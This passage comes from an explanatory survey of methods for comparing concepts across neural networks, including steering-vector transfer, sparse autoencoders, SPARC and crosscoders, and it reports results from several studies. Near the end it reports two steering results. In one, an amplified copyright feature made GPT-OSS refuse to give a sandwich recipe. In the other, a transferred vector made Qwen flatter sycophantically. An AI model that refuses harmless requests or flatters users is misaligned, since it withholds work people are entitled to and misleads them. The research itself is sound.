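Two networks' scores for a concept can be highly correlated even if neither network uses the concept, just as the earlier three-unit network represented brightness without using it. Steering can provide causal evidence, which a correlation cannot. If a steering vector carried across to the target network has the intended effect and random vectors do not, the target's later layers must respond to that direction.

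A classifier carried across by the map provides no such causal evidence, but it is still stronger evidence than a correlation between two separately trained vectors. The map is fitted without the concept labels, so the transfer tests a prediction about where the concept lies in the target space.

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, reading concepts transferred more reliably than steering with them. Carried classifiers kept 81 to 91 percent of the target's above-chance AUROC in all twelve transfers, while carried differences of means had 44 to 93 percent of the target's own steering effect. This comparison favors the classifiers because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by the separation between the two groups, the classifiers kept 65 to 79 percent, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in nine of the twelve transfers. The maps were also much less accurate on the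 truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

A carried vector can work without pointing in the same direction as the target model's own vector. For sentiment, the vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, but about 70 percent of its steering effect. Gemma's own vector had an AUROC of only 0.63, so most of it probably lay along directions unrelated to sentiment. A moderately high cosine can also be misleading. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the source's labels, the 95th percentile of the resulting cosines was as high as 0.66 for some pairs.

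Transferring a concept vector does not remove confounds. If the source network's "boat" vector represents water, the mapped vector will too, so the test inputs still have to show boats and water separately.

A transferred vector may convey only a broad category. Murphy and Brostow carried word vectors from language models into 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The vectors raised the intended class's score 23 percent as much as the classifier's own vector did, while shuffled controls had almost no effect. But about two-thirds of the increase also appeared in closely related classes, and the intended class rose more than any of them in only 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent expected by chance.

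## Comparing networks by concepts found in their activations

Researchers who build concept vectors from labelled examples can only compare concepts they have thought of. If a bird classifier has learned to rely on a watermark in its training photos, comparing vectors for "beak" and "wing" will not reveal it. Researchers can instead extract concepts from the activations and then match them across networks, as Mikriukov and colleagues did by overlapping the masks of NCAVs. Newer methods match concepts without masks, or learn one set of concepts for several networks.

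### Predicting one network's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* compares image classifiers one class at a time. For a class such as "blue jay", the researchers took the images that each network assigned to it and cut them into evenly spaced patches, because a patch is more likely than a whole photo to show a single concept. They then factorised network 1's activations for its patches, much as ICE does:

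$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1 .$$

Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept vector, and the matching column of U₁ gives that concept's strength in every patch. After finding concept vectors for network 2 in the same way, they pooled the two sets of patches and recomputed the strengths with the concept vectors held fixed, so both networks had concept strengths for the same patches.

The quickest way to match concepts is to correlate every column of U₁ with every column of U₂ and keep the highest correlation for each concept. But the factorisation may divide the same information differently in the two networks. Suppose network 1 has one concept for a dog's ears and snout together, and network 2 has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally, the combined concept correlates with each separate one at only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, even though both networks represent the same things.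 The researchers therefore treat this measure as a noisy lower bound. They used it to compare many layers and found that similarity declines with depth, but the factorisation could cause part of that decline.

Their more accurate measure predicts a concept's strengths u in network 1 from all of network 2's activations:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2 w - u \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

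The last term adds up the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In the dog example it would be 1, because the regression can add ears and snout together. The weights w are in effect a concept vector in network 2, fitted to network 1's scores instead of human labels. A low score means the regression found no direction in that layer of network 2 that tracks the concept, though another layer might have one.

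### Testing whether a missing concept matters

To test the method on a known difference, the researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photos, some with a pink square added. In one network's training data, the square appeared on 70 percent of the photos of the common eider, a duck, so it helped identify the species. In the other's, it appeared on half the photos of every species, so it didn't help. The first network had a concept that responded to the square. When the researchers used the second network's activations to predict that concept's strength, the correlation between predicted and actual strength was about zero. Two other eider concepts, for plumage and water, still matched well between the networks. The test shows that a low score can be specific to one concept, although a bright square is an easy case.

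The researchers then compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with the transformer ViT-S, ViT-S with the larger ViT-L, and DINO with MAE, two transformers with different pretraining. Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had a few concepts with low or medium similarity that contributed substantially to decisions. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of this concept from ViT-S was too high for images of weight plates and too low for images of people around the equipment.

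A *replacement test* checks whether such a mismatch affects decisions. The researchers replaced one concept's strengths in network 1 with those predicted from network 2, rebuilt the activations from U₁W₁, and ran the classifier on them. Any prediction introduces some error, so they compared the result with the one they got using strengths predicted from network 1's own activations. Poorer predictions changed the outputs more, but only for important concepts. Most of the difference in behaviour came from concepts of medium similarity and importance, so a list of concepts unique to each network would miss much of it.

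### Differences that extraction misses

Extraction can also miss a known difference. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compared two training stages of a small digit classifier, with 94 and 98 percent accuracy. When they factorised each stage separately, the images that best represented the concepts were practically the same. The stages differed in how they represented ambiguous digits, which had weaker concept strengths and so never appeared among the top images. In another test, they described bird photos by 112 concept scores and deleted the "spotted wing" score from one copy of the data. Factorisation gave nearly identical concepts for both copies, and the example they show was unrelated to spots.

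Their alternative compares distances instead of concept vectors. For each image i, it ranks every other image j by distance in networks A and B and computes

$$g_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^{A}_{ij} - r^{B}_{ij}}{\min(r^{A}_{ij},\, r^{B}_{ij})}\right),$$

where r is the rank and γ sets how quickly the value levels off. A negative value means that the two images are closer in A. Because of the division, a change from 1st to 101st neighbour counts far more than one from 500th to 600th. Clustering the images by these values gives groups that only one network places close together. In the bird test, the groups showed that the copy without the deleted score mixed spotted and plain wings.

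This method did better than factorisation at finding images that are closer together in one network than in the other, but it is designed to find almost exactly that. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise looking at the images as well as the score, and someone still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

### One dictionary for several networks

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a long list of directions, called a *dictionary*. For an activation a, one common version computes

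$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = zD,$$

where TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each row of D is the direction of one learned *feature*, and z gives the strength of every feature. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has units.

If researchers train an SAE on each network separately, they have to match the features afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by training one SAE with a separate encoder and dictionary for each network but a common numbering of the features. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen network i and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all M networks for the same images:

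$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)} \rVert_F .$$

Thasarathan and colleagues learned one set of 6,144 features for the last layers of three image transformers, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each feature has a direction in every network.

The *firing entropy* of a feature measures how evenly the networks share it. If p_i is the fraction of the feature's activations that occur in network i, and M is the number of networks, the firing entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i divided by log M. With three networks, it is 1 for a feature that is active equally often in all three, and log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63 for one that is active equally often in two and never in the third. More than 1,000 features had a firing entropy close to 1, and there was a second peak around 0.6. A few features were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

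Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature was active in all three networks at once, because a feature can be active equally often in each network without responding to the same image patches. Features were active in all three networks for 27 percent of activations in DINOv2, 33 percent in ViT and 34 percent in SigLIP. Among roughly the 100 most important features, the share was 50 to 80 percent. They conclude that important concepts tend to be universal. However, their measure of importance depends on a feature's average strength, so a feature that is active more often will tend to score higher on both importance and shared activation.

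*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the networks to use the same features. For each input, it adds up each feature's scores across the networks, then keeps the same top-scoring features for every network. It also trains each network's feature strengths to rebuild the other networks' activations. The paper applies the method to DINO and to CLIP's image and text encoders.

To measure agreement on a feature, they took the 50 test examples that activated it most in each network and counted how many had each label. The *Jaccard similarity* is the sum of each label's smaller count across the two networks, divided by the sum of the larger counts. If one network's examples are 40 buses and 10 cars and the other's are 30 buses and 20 trucks, the similarity is 30/70 ≈ 0.43. The table shows the average over all features.

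| Method | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.80 |
| SPARC without rebuilding other networks' activations | 0.73 |
| Each network selects its own features, with rebuilding | 0.26 |
| Each network selects its own features, without rebuilding | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Most of SPARC's advantage comes from selecting features jointly, which itself produces some of the agreement. Suppose a photo scores 9 for a feature in DINO and 0.5 in CLIP. The combined score of 9.5 can make the feature active in CLIP even if CLIP's score alone would be too low to select it. Both networks' top examples then come from the same pool, so 0.80 probably overstates how similar the networks are. Selecting features separately for each network at test time would be a stricter check.

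The score of 0.22 may also be unfair to the universal SAE, which explained only 11 percent of the variance in DINO's activations in this comparison. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both methods on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. SPARC explained more of the variance than the universal SAE when rebuilding another network's activations (41 percent versus 20 percent), but slightly less when rebuilding a network's own (55 percent versus 61 percent).

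Zhu and Luo propose one dictionary shared by all networks, plus a private dictionary for each network that plays a smaller role. The shared dictionary alone explained 54 percent of the variance. That figure comes from rebuilding each network's activations from its own feature strengths, so it is not evidence that the shared dictionary is better than SPARC at predicting one network from another.

### Shared features and exclusive ones

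*Crosscoders*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, are a related method for comparing language models. A crosscoder combines two models' activations for the same text into one list of feature strengths, and learns two vectors for each feature, d_A and d_B, to rebuild the two models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, classify features by the relative length of these vectors:

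$$R = \frac{\lVert d_A \rVert}{\lVert d_A \rVert + \lVert d_B \rVert}.$$

A feature with R near 0.5 is shared, one near 1 is exclusive to model A, and one near 0 is exclusive to model B.

The training method can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens when training penalises the lengths of the vectors. For example, suppose a concept has length 1 in a chat model and 0.1 in the base model it came from, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. For a feature of strength 1, training minimises (s − d)² + 0.2d, where s is the true length and d the learned one. The best d is s − 0.1, which is 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

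The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, each exclusive to one model. The penalty is the same for one feature with a vector of length 1 in each model as for two features that each have a vector of length 1 in only one model, so it does not favour the shared version.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues found the multiples β of a feature's chat-model vector that best fit the base and chat activations, then computed β_base/β_chat. This ratio is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. In Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed more detailed versions of this check. Replacing the length penalty with a limit on the number of active features in each batch of texts largely solved the problem.

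Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, and the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average R of only 0.89. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's vectors at zero. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes the reverse approach, which reserves features that must have the same vector in both models and penalises them less.

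Every feature in Llama's reserved part is designed to be exclusive to Llama, so finding a feature there is not evidence that Qwen lacks it. As a separate check, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to transfer the feature's vector to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. A low rating supports exclusivity, but Armstrong and colleagues found that a transfer can also fail because the texts used to fit the map did not suit the concept.

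Qwen had an exclusive feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Across five training runs that differed in their random start or in the size of the reserved part, the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. GPT-OSS had an exclusive feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, which the researchers had not anticipated. Suppressing it stopped these refusals, and amplifying it made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a sandwich recipe. But most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates that other tests can confirm.

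### Learned features or labelled concepts?

Learned features need no labelled examples, but someone has to name them afterwards. As a compromise, Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *CAN*, use CLIP and unlabelled images to match individual units to words from a list. They compared a network trained on artificial objects with one trained on natural objects. For underwater scenes, the first had units for "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", while the second had units for "anemone fish" and "sea slug". This method removes the need to label images, but it still cannot identify concepts missing from the word list.

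The meaning of a learned feature is also less certain at first than that of a CAV. A CAV has an intended meaning that researchers can test on labelled examples, whereas the name of a learned feature is a guess based on the inputs that activate it most. For example, an automatic procedure named one GPT-OSS feature "OpenAI", but steering with it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

Both approaches can produce false differences. For CAVs, these come from sampling noise, which split halves can measure, and from confounds in the probe data. For learned dictionaries, they also come from the training penalty, the random start and the way a concept is divided into features. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their joint features with those of SAEs trained on each network alone, and counted a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Only 23 percent matched for SigLIP, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 38 percent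 for ViT. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss, but two SAEs trained on the same network from different random starts might also disagree. Training each dictionary several times and keeping the features that recur would serve much the same purpose as split halves do for CAVs.

Difference-of-means vectors use the activations directly, whereas a dictionary loses whatever it cannot reconstruct. Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference between Gemma's base and chat models their crosscoders captured. Adding the features' contributions closed 59 percent of the gap between the models' outputs over whole responses, but adding the part the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The features closed 78 percent of the gap on the first nine tokens.

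A dictionary may also have no single feature for a concept of interest. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the crosscoder's 131,072 features with Llama vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", which researchers had built by subtracting mean activations. The highest cosine similarity between any vector and any feature was 0.38. But researchers would have built a difference-of-means vector for copyright refusal only if they already suspected that the models differed in it.

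Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested single features as detectors of 432 labelled concepts. The best SPARC feature for each concept had an average loss of 0.54 to 0.56, compared with about 0.64 for the universal SAE and 0.69 for guessing. Requiring SPARC's features to rebuild other networks' activations, which aligns the networks, made them worse detectors. These tests compare dictionaries only with each other. A direct comparison with CAVs would use the same labelled examples to choose a feature and to compute a CAV as a difference of means, then measure the AUROC of both on new examples.

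### Using the two together

A shared dictionary can carry a labelled concept vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to the "sycophantic" vector. They then averaged the same features' Qwen vectors, weighted by that similarity:

$$v_{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \cos\!\left(v_{\text{Llama}},\, d_i^{\text{Llama}}\right).$$

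Steering Qwen with the resulting vector produced flattery much like Llama's, even though no single feature closely matched the original vector. As with any vector transferred between networks, a control should put random vectors through the same procedure.

Researchers can also use a dictionary to find a possible difference between models and CAVs to test it. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature found in only one model does not imply that the other lacks the concept. For copyright refusal, researchers could collect requests for protected texts and similar requests for out-of-copyright texts, then compute the difference between the two sets' mean activations in both GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. If both vectors separated new requests of the two kinds, and other cues in the requests could not explain this, both models would represent copyright status but only one would use it to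 refuse.
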